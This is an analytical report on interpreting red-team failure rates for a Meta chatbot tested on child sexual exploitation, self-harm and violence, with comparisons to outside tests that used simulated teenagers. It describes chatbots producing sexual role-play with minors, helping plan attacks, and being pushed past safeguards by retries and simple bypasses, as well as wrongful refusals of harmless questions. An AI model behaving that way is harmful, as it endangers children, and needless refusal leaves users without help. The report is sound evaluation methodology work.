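Sometimes a few similar cases account for the whole increase in a failure rate. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents that handle payments would make transfers they had no permission to make. At three of its difficulty levels, one type of attack succeeded in 112 of 2,183 attempts when carried out as a conversation, but in only 1 of 2,184 when sent as a single message. Success rates for the other types hardly differed between the two formats. A single weakness in Meta's chatbot could likewise have produced much of one category's failure rate if the testers had written many variations on the same conversation.

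McCoy mentioned the severity of some "conversation types," which may mean that Meta tested whole conversations, although people also use "conversation" for a single question and answer. Meta had tested an earlier language model, *Llama 2* (2023), with both 1,351 single-message prompts and 623 conversations. The failure rate in a mixed test like that depends partly on how many of each kind it includes.

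### Several tries at the same case

Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time. One that refuses at first may give a violating response if a tester sends the message fifty times. If testers count a case as a failure after any violating response, repeating messages can raise the failure rate without any change in the chatbot.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculated how large the effect can be. If each try has a probability *p* of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a violation on each try therefore has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, the number used in one published experiment.

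Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with 160 prompts from an earlier study, which had sent each prompt once and reported a failure rate of 31%. They sent each prompt 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and 83% of the prompts produced a failure at least once. The two studies used different graders, but that is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap.

Repeated tries could have raised Meta's figures. Suppose testers tried every case five times and counted any violation as a failure, and all the cases were equally difficult. By the same formula, the product would have reached 66.8% by breaking the rules on only about 20% of tries. With one try per case, it would have had to break them on 66.8% of tries.

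### Prompts that had already worked

Red teams often save the messages that got violating responses from a chatbot and use them again on later versions. This lets the developer check whether a known problem has gone away, but it also makes the failure rate depend on how the testers collected their prompts.

Meta did something like this for child safety when it developed Llama 3. Experts held red-teaming sessions to look for ways the model could produce harmful content, and Meta used the sessions to expand the benchmarks it tracked the model with. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the share of prompts that came from successful attacks.

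In a hypothetical test, 200 of 1,000 prompts draw a violating response, a failure rate of 20%. The testers keep only those 200 and add 100 new prompts of the same average difficulty as the original set. If all 200 old prompts and 20 of the new ones draw violating responses, the next test has 220 failures in 300 cases, or 73%, even though the product has not become any worse.

Reused prompts can also make a product look safer than it is, because developers may have trained it to refuse those exact messages. It could then pass the test and still fail on slightly different wording. Without the history of the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the choice of prompts raised or lowered Meta's three rates.

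### With or without filters

A finished chatbot usually consists of a language model and separate filters that check messages and replies. Testing the model alone shows what it will write, while testing the whole system shows what would reach a user. Meta does both. It said it had evaluated Muse Spark before and after applying protections, including against its child safety policies.

The difference can be large. Meta reported how much its filter, Llama Guard 3, reduced violations by the biggest Llama 3 model when it checked both the user's messages and the replies:

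| Category | Reduction in violations with the filter |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 59% |
| Sex-related crimes | 88% |
| Violent crimes | 80% |
| Hate | 91% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 62% |

If the 66.8% came from a model without filters, and a filter worked as well on it as on Llama 3, the rate for the complete product would have been about 27%. This figure is only illustrative, because the June 2025 test may have used a different model and harder prompts. Reports of the testimony refer to a "product," which suggests a complete system, but witnesses and journalists could easily use that word for a model still in development.

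### Human graders and model graders

Meta could have used either human raters or AI models to decide which replies broke the rules for the June 2025 report. It used human raters for *Llama 2*. In its 2025 tests of rival chatbots, contractors logged the replies in spreadsheets, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026). Large tests now often use AI models as graders because paying people to read thousands of replies is expensive.

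Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four model graders the same 596 replies, each already labeled by three people. One grader was a classifier, a model trained to sort harmful replies from harmless ones. The others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The failure rates below follow from Gao's published accuracy figures.

| Grader | Replies marked harmful, out of 596 | Failure rate |
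|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 45% |
| Dedicated classifier | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% |

The replies were identical, so the whole difference comes from the grader. Gao did not tune the instructions for the three general models, and a company of Meta's size would presumably use a better grader than the weakest of them.

Better graders still make mistakes. The model grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) agreed with human labels on 234 of 270 replies. It missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 harmless replies, so it made the tested chatbots look somewhat safer than they were. The two human experts also disagreed on some replies. They scored 0.69 on a common scale of agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

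*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much larger errors in the other direction. Human labelers read 6,642 replies that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other graders, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance on a sample split equally between harmful and harmless replies. But the audit was unusually difficult for graders. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a grader many chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply. A test with one try per case should be less affected.

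Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes in style alone could raise the share of harmful replies a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. That would be a particular problem when grading Meta's AI characters, because Meta designs them to speak in different voices.

If the size of a grader's errors is known, it is possible to estimate the true rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026) gives the relation, which Chouldechova and colleagues also use in a slightly different form:

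reported rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The grader in *ATTCK-R* missed 14.8% of violations and flagged 9.6% of harmless replies. If Meta's grader had made errors at those rates, a reported failure rate of 66.8% would correspond to a true rate of 75.6%. Gao's dedicated classifier missed fewer violations but flagged about 16% of harmless replies. Its error rates would put the true rate at 62.4%, a difference of 13 points even though both graders are fairly good.

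Grading errors can also make one category's failure rate look higher than another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each break the rules half of the time, and a grader judges 80% of each one's replies correctly. But the reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader tends to miss violations by one chatbot and wrongly flag acceptable replies from the other. The same could happen with two subjects, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders' accuracy varied by subject. Part of the difference between Meta's results on child sexual exploitation and on self-harm could therefore be due to grading.

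### Borderline replies and wrongful refusals

Even with perfect grading, the failure rate depends on which violations count as failures. The raters for *Llama 2* used a five-point scale on which 3, 4 and 5 meant no safety violation, and 2 meant a mild or moderate one. In June 2025, Meta may have counted mild violations as failures, or only serious ones. McCoy called some of the material severe, but the published accounts do not give a figure for how much.

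*AMT-X* (2026), a study of automated red teaming, shows how much the definition of success can change the result. Under a lenient standard, which required only one important piece of usable information in the reply, between 97.6% and 100% of its attacks succeeded. A strict standard, which required complete, realistic and workable detail, lowered the success rate by 19 to 33 percentage points. The lenient standard may suit a subject like child sexual exploitation, where a reply can break the rules without giving instructions, but it would count a single bad sentence the same as a long abusive scene.

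Some prompts are borderline. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activities from an earlier test, which had counted any helpful answer as a violation of OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one of the prompts would clearly violate the policy, but that seven were borderline and two were harmless. A chatbot could therefore have a high failure rate in that category just by answering reasonable questions.

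In child safety tests, companies cannot lawfully produce some of the material they most want to prevent, so red teams may use legal content or related scenarios instead, as explained in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) by the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse. If Meta's testers worked this way, some failures in the first category may have been replies to substitute requests, and a grader would have had to decide how close those replies came to the illegal material.

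A chatbot can also fail by refusing a harmless request. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI engaged with hate speech and eating disorder behavior but refused legitimate questions about friendship and growing up. Meta normally counts violations and false refusals separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both rates, since a model that refused everything would never break the rules but would be useless. Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0% of requests in one test of false refusals.

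Meta's three figures probably leave out wrongful refusals, given McCoy's description of policy violations. If the figures did include them, some failures would have come from excessive caution, and the product would have been less dangerous than the percentages suggest.

### How many cases lie behind the percentages

No published account gives the number of test cases, but the percentages give some indication of it. The calculations below are this report's own, not Meta's or the court's.

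If each category had 250 cases, the three rates would correspond to exactly 167, 159 and 137 failures. Any whole number of cases out of 250 is a multiple of 0.4%, but only a quarter of percentages with one decimal place are. If each category had thousands of cases, all three rates would be multiples of 0.4% by chance about once in 64 times. This favors 250 cases per category, but less strongly than the 1-in-64 figure suggests, because a pattern that fit 200 or 500 cases would have looked just as convincing.

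Other category sizes also fit the rounded percentages. If the categories were equally large, the smallest size that fits is 217 cases, with 145, 138 and 119 failures. The next two are 250 and 283, and many larger sizes work. The categories may have differed in size. If Meta wrote 250 cases for each of the five harms in the category names, the second category would have had 750 cases, and 477 failures would give exactly 63.6%.

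If the 66.8% figure is a simple proportion and not a weighted average, the first category must have included at least 184 test cases, because no smaller number can produce a rate that rounds to 66.8%.

A test set with hundreds of prompts would also be normal for Meta. The Next Web describes a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts from the company's tests of rival chatbots. At least 239 of those prompts concerned sex or romance.

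If each category did have 250 cases, chance alone would make the rates uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The usual formula for a 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of cases. For the first category, that is 1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332/250), or 5.8 points.

| Category | Failures out of 250 | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 167 | 66.8% | 61.0% to 72.6% |
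| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 159 | 63.6% | 57.6% to 69.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 137 | 54.8% | 48.6% to 61.0% |

The 3.2-point gap between the first two categories is within the range that chance often produces. It is about 0.8 times its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by luck, and a gap generally has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance. A different sample of 250 cases per category could easily have reversed the order. Distinguishing a gap this size from chance would take about 1,700 cases per category.

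The 12-point gap between child sexual exploitation and suicide/self-harm has a *z* of about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although differences in grading or prompt difficulty could still account for it. The remaining gap, between the second and third categories, is borderline, with a *z* of 2.0.

These margins assume that every case is a separate piece of evidence. Testers often write several versions of one scenario, and a chatbot that fails on the first version tends to fail on the rest. In the extreme case of 25 scenarios with ten versions each, where all ten versions of a scenario always have the same outcome, the margin on 66.8% would be 18 points instead of 5.8.

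Repeating a test can also give a different result. *AMT-X* ran its set of 42 attacks three times, and the strict success rate varied by 12 points between runs. Results from a set of 250 should vary less, but a test of that size still doesn't justify the decimal place in 66.8%, and the evidence supports only "about two-thirds".

### Details missing from the public record

Published safety tests commonly include the information missing here. *MinorBench* (2025), which tests how chatbots respond to requests unsuitable for children, is a useful comparison because Meta's categories may have been about the same size. It gave each of six models 299 prompts under four sets of instructions, named the model that graded the replies, and calculated margins of error.

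| Missing from the public record | A published test that gives it |
|---|---|
| Number of cases | *MinorBench*: 299 prompts per model and set of instructions |
| Grader | *MinorBench*: Claude 3.5 Haiku, an AI model made by Anthropic |
| Kinds of prompt | *Llama 2*: 1,351 single messages and 623 conversations |
| Severity scale | *Llama 2*: five points, with mild violations separate |
| Pass mark | *A Coin Flip for Safety*: harmful from level 3 of 5 upward |
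| Model version | Muse Spark report: the named model, in its "Thinking" configuration |

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026, has an appendix on sample sizes and confidence intervals. The June 2025 report may have left these details out because it was an internal document for people who probably knew how the test worked. Or they may be on pages that the lawyers did not show to the jury or that Axios did not describe.

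The Tech Coalition warns in its guidance against reading failure counts without this context, because 500 harmful replies mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million, and a high count may reflect more thorough testing. The coalition's members have an obvious interest in this argument, since it discourages the public from judging companies by their failures. Meta's results are already percentages, so the number of attempts matters less, but the thoroughness of testing still matters fully because a determined red team and a careless one could report very different rates for the same chatbot.

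## What do red-team failure rates say about ordinary use?

Andy Stone's post on X addressed only whether Meta had launched the product. Meta also objected to the test, saying that testers had designed it to elicit violations and so it "does not reflect how users experience the product." That wording is odd for a product that supposedly never had users, and it may be Meta's standard reply to red-team results.

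The argument is mostly right about how often ordinary users would see a violating response, but it is much weaker for people who want such responses and for people who get them without asking.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test can predict ordinary use only if its messages resemble those ordinary users send, though red-team messages usually don't.

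### How often users would see a failure

The number of violating responses that reach users is a product of three numbers:

violations = conversations × share that touch the subject × failure rate in those conversations

Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, touch on child sexual exploitation. If 5% of those 1,000 produce a violating response, users get 50 violating responses. At the 66.8% failure rate in Meta's test, they get 668, which is still only about one for every 1,500 of the million conversations.

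Every input except the 66.8% is invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of conversations that touch on the subject.

| Share of a million conversations that touch the subject | Violations at 5% | Violations at 66.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 668 |
| 1% | 500 | 6,680 |

A fairly safe chatbot whose users often raise the subject (500 violations) could therefore produce nearly as many violations as a bad one whose users seldom do (668). The June 2025 report doesn't help estimate how often users raise the subject. Its failure rate would apply to ordinary use only if ordinary users wrote the way Meta's testers did, and most probably don't. Many conversations about child sexual exploitation are harmless, such as a parent asking about warning signs or a student asking about the law, and a chatbot can answer without breaking any rule.

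There is little evidence about the share. *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study by Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), reports that Chu and colleagues found harmful content in more than a quarter of about 17,000 conversations with companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. The chatbots went along with most of the sexual or violent messages. Users had chosen to share these conversations, so striking ones may be overrepresented, and "harmful content" covers far more than the exploitation of children. But Meta's AI characters are closer to companions than to a homework helper, so 0.1% could be too low for sexual subjects in general.

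A small rate can also mean many cases when enough people use a product. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. From this, it estimated that about two million children had done so. If each of them had one conversation a week, and 0.1% of those conversations touched on child exploitation, there would be 100 violations a week at the 5% rate and 1,336 at the 66.8% rate. The survey covers every company's chatbots, not just Meta's.

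The rarity of these conversations is a good reason to red-team, because a test that reflected how users experience the product would have been a slow way to find the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 668 violations in the example, a reviewer would have to read about 4,500 conversations picked at random. With 50 violations, the reviewer would have to read about 60,000. Kaur does a similar calculation for safety benchmarks. A clean result on 299 prompts rules out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but ruling out much rarer harms takes more prompts than anyone can run.

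### Violations that nobody went looking for

Meta's argument works best if violating responses come mainly from hostile messages. Outside testers have found failures that took no pressure at all.

In its August 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media found that Meta AI had become much better at filtering sexual content for teen accounts. But it sometimes missed a dangerous situation if the user described it without explicit words. When a tester described grooming by a teacher, for example, the chatbot failed to urge the user to tell a trusted adult and the authorities. A real victim could easily write such a message, but a test like Meta's might not count the chatbot's omission as a failure.

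Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found the same weakness in mental health when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that autumn. All four chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before, but they consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions in teenagers. Red-team cases written in blunt language could miss such failures.

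Sometimes the chatbot, not the user, brings up sex. According to Common Sense Media, Meta's AI companions occasionally started role-play about drugs with teen accounts, and some of it turned sexual. The companions also sent testers sexualized pictures of themselves. Steel and colleagues cite a study of user reviews of Replika, a companion app, in which people complained of uninvited sexual advances that continued after they objected. This behavior increases the share of conversations that touch on sex, whatever users wanted to talk about.

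Long-term use may reveal problems that a short test misses. Testers often use new accounts, while a real user builds up a history that the chatbot can use. Meta AI stored one test account's remarks about weight and hunger, but not harmless details such as a liking for history class, and brought up the weight loss again in later chats. Steel and colleagues used new accounts to isolate the products' safeguards, but acknowledge that a chatbot that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks can do harm that a single exchange cannot.

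### Users who keep trying

Some users behave like red teamers. An adult who wants sexual stories about children has reason to try again after a refusal, and a distressed teenager may return to the same subject every night. Judge Biedscheid made a related point in August about people who do not use Meta's chatbots as intended.

The failure rate on one try understates the risk for a persistent user. If each try had an independent 66.8% chance of drawing a violating response, a user who tried three times would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.332³). At 5% per try, three tries would give only a 14% chance, and it would take 22 tries to reach 66.8%. Lowering the rate therefore doesn't stop a patient user, but it does mean they would probably need many more tries.

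The tries are unlikely to be independent, however. If 668 of 1,000 messages always produced a violation and the other 332 never did, sending each message three times would still produce a violation for only 66.8% of them. Real messages presumably fall between this case and full independence, so three identical tries would produce at least one violation between 66.8% and 96% of the time.

People also change their approach after a refusal, which could raise their chance of success on the next try. A company could lower that chance by making the chatbot more cautious after a suspicious request or by suspending the account. If Meta's testers already counted a long conversation or several tries as one case, the 96% figure would include the effect of persistence twice.

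There is some direct evidence of the effect of persistence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT for its November 2026 report *Safety Not Found*. Researchers opened four accounts in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, using birth dates that made the users 13. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 41% of them.

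The researchers then retried the prompts that ChatGPT had answered safely, using simple ways around its safeguards. The share of all prompts with a harmful reply rose to 82%. Since only 59% of the prompts were left to retry, about seven in ten of those must have led to harmful replies on the retry.

The rise from 41% to 82% is large, though luck may account for part of it. If every try had a 41% chance of producing a harmful answer, two more tries at each remaining prompt, with the same wording, would have brought the total to 79%. The 82% is also a total over several attempts, so it does not mean that ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 82% of messages. The group's own statement, carried by Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), presents the two figures as the share of harmful responses before and after "simple bypass techniques."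 The group also said its earlier research was helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it has a stake in how people read the numbers.

For child sexual exploitation, persistent users matter more than average ones. A violation rate of one conversation in 1,500 would not be very reassuring if most of the violations occurred in conversations with a few adults who were seeking them. Meta's test probably resembled those users' experience more than anyone else's.

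### Outside tests with simulated minors

Hardly any published test covers child sexual exploitation, the subject of the 66.8% figure. Steel and colleagues excluded child sexual abuse material because of its legal status, and *Safety Not Found* had no category for sexual exploitation.

The Wall Street Journal's April 2025 investigation comes closest. Over several months, its reporters tested Meta's official assistant and user-made chatbots while claiming to be underage, according to Nerdschalk's *Meta’s Celebrity AI Chatbots Caught Having Sexual Conversations with Users*. Chatbots with licensed celebrity voices described sexual fantasies to the reporters, according to Jackson's (2025) summary of the findings, *Meta's AI Chatbots Using Celebrities' Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters*.

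The Journal's coverage gives examples but no failure rate, as does the Common Sense Media assessment of 28 August 2025, for which testers used teen accounts on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. The testers reported that explicit role-play sometimes got through but did not publish how many times they had tried. Such examples prove that a released chatbot could behave badly with a minor, but not how often it did.

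Other companies' chatbots gave mixed results on sexual content. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) rated Grok, xAI's chatbot, unsafe for teenagers because it often generated sexual material and was poor at identifying users under 18. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which tested it before and after OpenAI introduced settings for teenagers in August 2026. A high failure rate with minors is therefore avoidable, at least when users ask fairly directly.

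In this last assessment, one of the largest, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it, mostly on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. ChatGPT provided one for 77% of those prompts before the launch and 74% after it, well short of the 95% the testers required. Most of the failures were omissions, and ChatGPT generally did not give out self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating.

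OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). Meta made nearly the same argument, but OpenAI supplied a detail that outsiders could check. Testers had complained that parents received no alerts when new teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. OpenAI said that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start.

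The testers checked their records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Common Sense Media published OpenAI's point and stood by its own interpretation. Meta could have defended itself in the same way, by naming how its test differed from ordinary use, but its quoted objection was general.

A test can also understate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. The *ChatGPT for Teens* testers ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, while writing as younger teenagers. The teen protections never turned on, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A teenager who lies about their age when signing up may therefore get a less protected product than the one most testers saw.

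### Why these rates cannot be ranked against 66.8%

Ranking Meta's product by comparing published failure percentages can be very misleading, as two tests of Meta AI show.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios about planning violence, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that Meta AI's replies were among the worst of the more than 700 collected, and that it helped in virtually every interaction.

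Steel and colleagues published nearly the opposite result in June 2026. They had an AI model attack four companies' chatbots in conversations that started harmlessly and escalated. Of the 420 attacks, 35% succeeded. The success rate was 5% against Meta AI, the lowest of the consumer apps, and 67% against Google's Gemini app. Meta's filter usually blocked the conversation before the language model could answer.

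So the same product looks like one of the worst chatbots in one test and one of the best in the other. Meta may have improved its filter in the meantime. The tests also covered different subjects, though both included violence, and used different standards for failure. Steel and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply scored at least four out of five for both convincingness and specificity, so a vague or partial answer would not have counted as a failure. Their attacks imitated a determined user with some knowledge of how to overcome refusals, and they say the test does not represent someone who is just asking for information.

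For the Center's first test of ChatGPT, in 2025, researchers wrote 20 set prompts for each invented teenager and collected 1,200 replies, of which 638 (53%) were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The table compares these tests with Meta's.

| Test | Subject | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2025 report on a Meta product | Child sexual exploitation | Probably a reply that broke Meta's content policy | 66.8% |
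| The Center's first ChatGPT test (Education Week) | Risks to simulated teenagers, including drugs | A harmful reply | 53% of 1,200 replies |
| The Center and CNN on Meta AI (IBTimes UK) | Planning violence | Help with an attack | Nearly every interaction |
| Steel and colleagues on Meta AI | Six kinds of harm, excluding child sexual abuse material | A convincing and specific harmful reply at any point in a conversation | 5% |
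| *ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media), after launch | Mental health | No crisis resource where psychiatrists wanted one | 26% of 201 prompts |
| *Safety Not Found* (Tech Times UK) | Self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | Enabling or normalizing content, even with a warning | 41%, then 82% after further attempts |

No two rows in the table measure the same thing. A reply that warned a teenager about extreme dieting and then gave a sample menu would fail the last test. It might pass Steel and colleagues' test if the menu was vague, and it would fall outside Meta's first category. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims about which system is safer depend on mismatched comparisons like these, or on tests that don't measure what the testers intended.

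A single test can rank chatbots fairly. Steel and colleagues used the same attacker and grader for every chatbot, so their results are good evidence that Meta AI resisted those attacks better than Gemini. Common Sense Media ran identical prompts before and after OpenAI's launch, so its results can be compared over time, though OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in those weeks.

The missing comparison also limits what we can conclude about Meta's product from the 66.8% failure rate. Kaur points out that a method that gets harmful replies from 90% of unsafe models is uninformative if it also gets them from 90% of safe ones. Meta's result would be unremarkable if a well-protected chatbot failed 65% of the same test cases, but would show a serious problem with the product if that chatbot failed only 5%. Meta could find out by running the cases on another chatbot.

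### Meta's tests of its rivals

Meta was collecting results from other companies' chatbots by that summer. Covalen ran the project for Meta, known internally as Cannes, in which WIRED found that contractors posed as minors. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors made dummy accounts for users under 18 and sent written prompts and images. They finished the August 2025 round two months after the date on the June report, and the work was still going on in April 2026.

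Like a red team, the contractors used prompts meant to draw answers that the chatbots should refuse. The spreadsheet WIRED saw included hundreds of prompts on suicide and self-harm and hundreds more on eating disorders. At least 6% involved sex or romance, a much broader subject than child sexual exploitation. If that mix was typical, Meta would have learned more about how its rivals handled self-harm than about how they handled child sexual exploitation, the first category in the June 2025 report.

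eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reported that Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing products, and Meta evidently thought adversarial prompts in a child's voice were worth trying tens of thousands of times. Meta therefore can't easily dismiss adversarial results as meaningless, but it can consistently object to the 66.8% figure, because a test can show which of two chatbots is easier to provoke without predicting how often either will misbehave in ordinary use.

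If Meta gave its own chatbots the same prompts as the other companies' chatbots and graded all the replies by one standard, it has a fair comparison that the public lacks. Nothing published shows that it did, or that the prompts overlapped with those in the June 2025 test. The other companies had no part in the work. According to The Decoder, Character.AI said the testing broke its terms of service, Google said it had not approved the testing, and OpenAI was looking into it. Meta said it had not trained its own models on the replies. The documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with them.

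## What did Meta do about chatbots and minors before and after the test?

Meta's safety staff were objecting to romantic chatbots involving minors about 17 months before the report dated June 2025. Their messages became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the New Mexico trial, in a filing with emails and chats the state had obtained in discovery. Reuters covered the filing in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff."

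### Objections from safety staff in 2024

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think a product that "creates U18 [under-18] romantic AI's for adults" was "advisable or defensible." He worried that adults might build a romantic companion with the persona of a minor. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors."

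Nick Clegg, who ran global policy at Meta until early 2025, warned in an email that sexual interactions might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" and predicted a backlash.

If the June 2025 report followed the published definitions that its category names resemble, sexual conversations of both kinds would fall under child sexual exploitation. Senior people at Meta had therefore foreseen this type of failure well before the test measured it. Meta released the chatbots in early 2024, around the time Sinha and Davis were writing.

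### Zuckerberg's part

Mark Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. What they contain about his decisions comes from other people at the company.

| Date | Document | Position attributed to Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Message from an employee whose name is redacted | Block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, and stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance |
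| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Be "less restrictive than proposed," and let adults have "racier" conversations about sex |
| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | No parental controls for the chatbots |

The March messages are the most damaging to Meta but also the least direct evidence. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision." The employee was repeating what managers had said Zuckerberg decided. They may have reported his decision accurately or used his name to end an argument.

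*Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, quotes a reader who raised this possibility the day after the Reuters story. The reader, a friend of the blogger with long experience at a large company, warned that a manager's claim about the chief executive is not the chief executive's own statement. The blogger accepted the point but added that Meta had still released the chatbots to teenagers.

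Andy Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He argued that even those documents helped Meta, because they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. On X, he said this contradicted Reuters' headline.

Stone had good grounds to deny that Zuckerberg wanted sexually explicit chatbots for children. But his post on X referred to young people in general, while the February message refers to "at least younger teens," which leaves the position on older teenagers open. A ban on explicit conversations also leaves room for romantic ones. In the March messages, the employees said that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. Until August 2025, Meta's content standards made roughly the same distinction between explicit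 and romantic conversations.

Sinha and Davis gave their opinions in their own words, so their messages are better evidence of what Meta knew than the secondhand accounts are of what Zuckerberg decided.

### Restrictions in spring 2025

On 10 March 2025, Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, said at the SXSW conference that AI guardrails had been an "overcorrection." She said Meta did not want a "free-for-all" but did want to move toward more freedom of expression. 404 Media reported her remarks in late April in *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*.

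By then, The Wall Street Journal had published its investigation of the chatbots. It cited people familiar with the decision who said that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser guardrails to make the chatbots more engaging, and that the changes included exempting romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content. Their account is consistent with the 2024 meeting summary, but both are secondhand. While the Journal was still reporting the story, Meta sharply limited explicit audio conversations in celebrities' voices.

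Three days after the Journal's story, 404 Media tried to open AI Studio on Instagram using several accounts with under-18 birth dates. Each got an error message that the page wasn't available, while accounts registered to adults could still open it. Meta did not immediately explain the block, but the timing makes a technical fault unlikely.

If the block was still in place when Meta got its test results on 6 June, teenagers who had given their real age could not browse or build characters in AI Studio on Instagram. This is in Meta's favor if the tested product was a version of AI Studio. But the block did not cut teenagers off from every character, because Common Sense Media's testers were still talking to Meta's AI companions through teen accounts that August. Adults kept full access, including any who wanted the kind of character Sinha had warned about.

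### The decision not to launch

Stone's post of 16 February 2026 is the only public account of what Meta did with the results. He credited red teaming for the decision not to launch, but did not say when the decision was made or who made it. Developers often respond to a bad result by retraining the model or adding filters, then testing again. Meta may have tried this before giving up, or it may have dropped the product at once. Other reasons, such as cost or a change of plans, may also have contributed. Stone's remark that this is why Meta tests products implies that the results were decisive, but no internal record of the decision is public.

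If his account is right, Meta acted differently than in 2024, when it went ahead with companion chatbots over the objections of its safety staff. A measured failure rate may have been harder to dismiss than a colleague's opinion. Meta had also seen from the Journal's story, only weeks before the test, how releasing such a product could hurt the company.

### Changes for teenagers, August 2025 to January 2026

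Meta next changed how its chatbots treated teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters published parts of the content standards. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta promised changes to the chatbots on its three main platforms, Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. They would no longer act out sexual attraction when talking to minors, and if a young user brought up self-harm, they would point to expert help instead of discussing it directly. AP News' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots* (2025) reported on 2 September that Meta and OpenAI were adjusting how their chatbots responded to teenagers in distress.

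These changes dealt with sex and self-harm, which the June 2025 report also covered. The overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because journalists and senators had been pressing Meta on the same subjects. But the promise implies that Meta's public chatbots could still discuss these subjects with minors nearly three months after the report.

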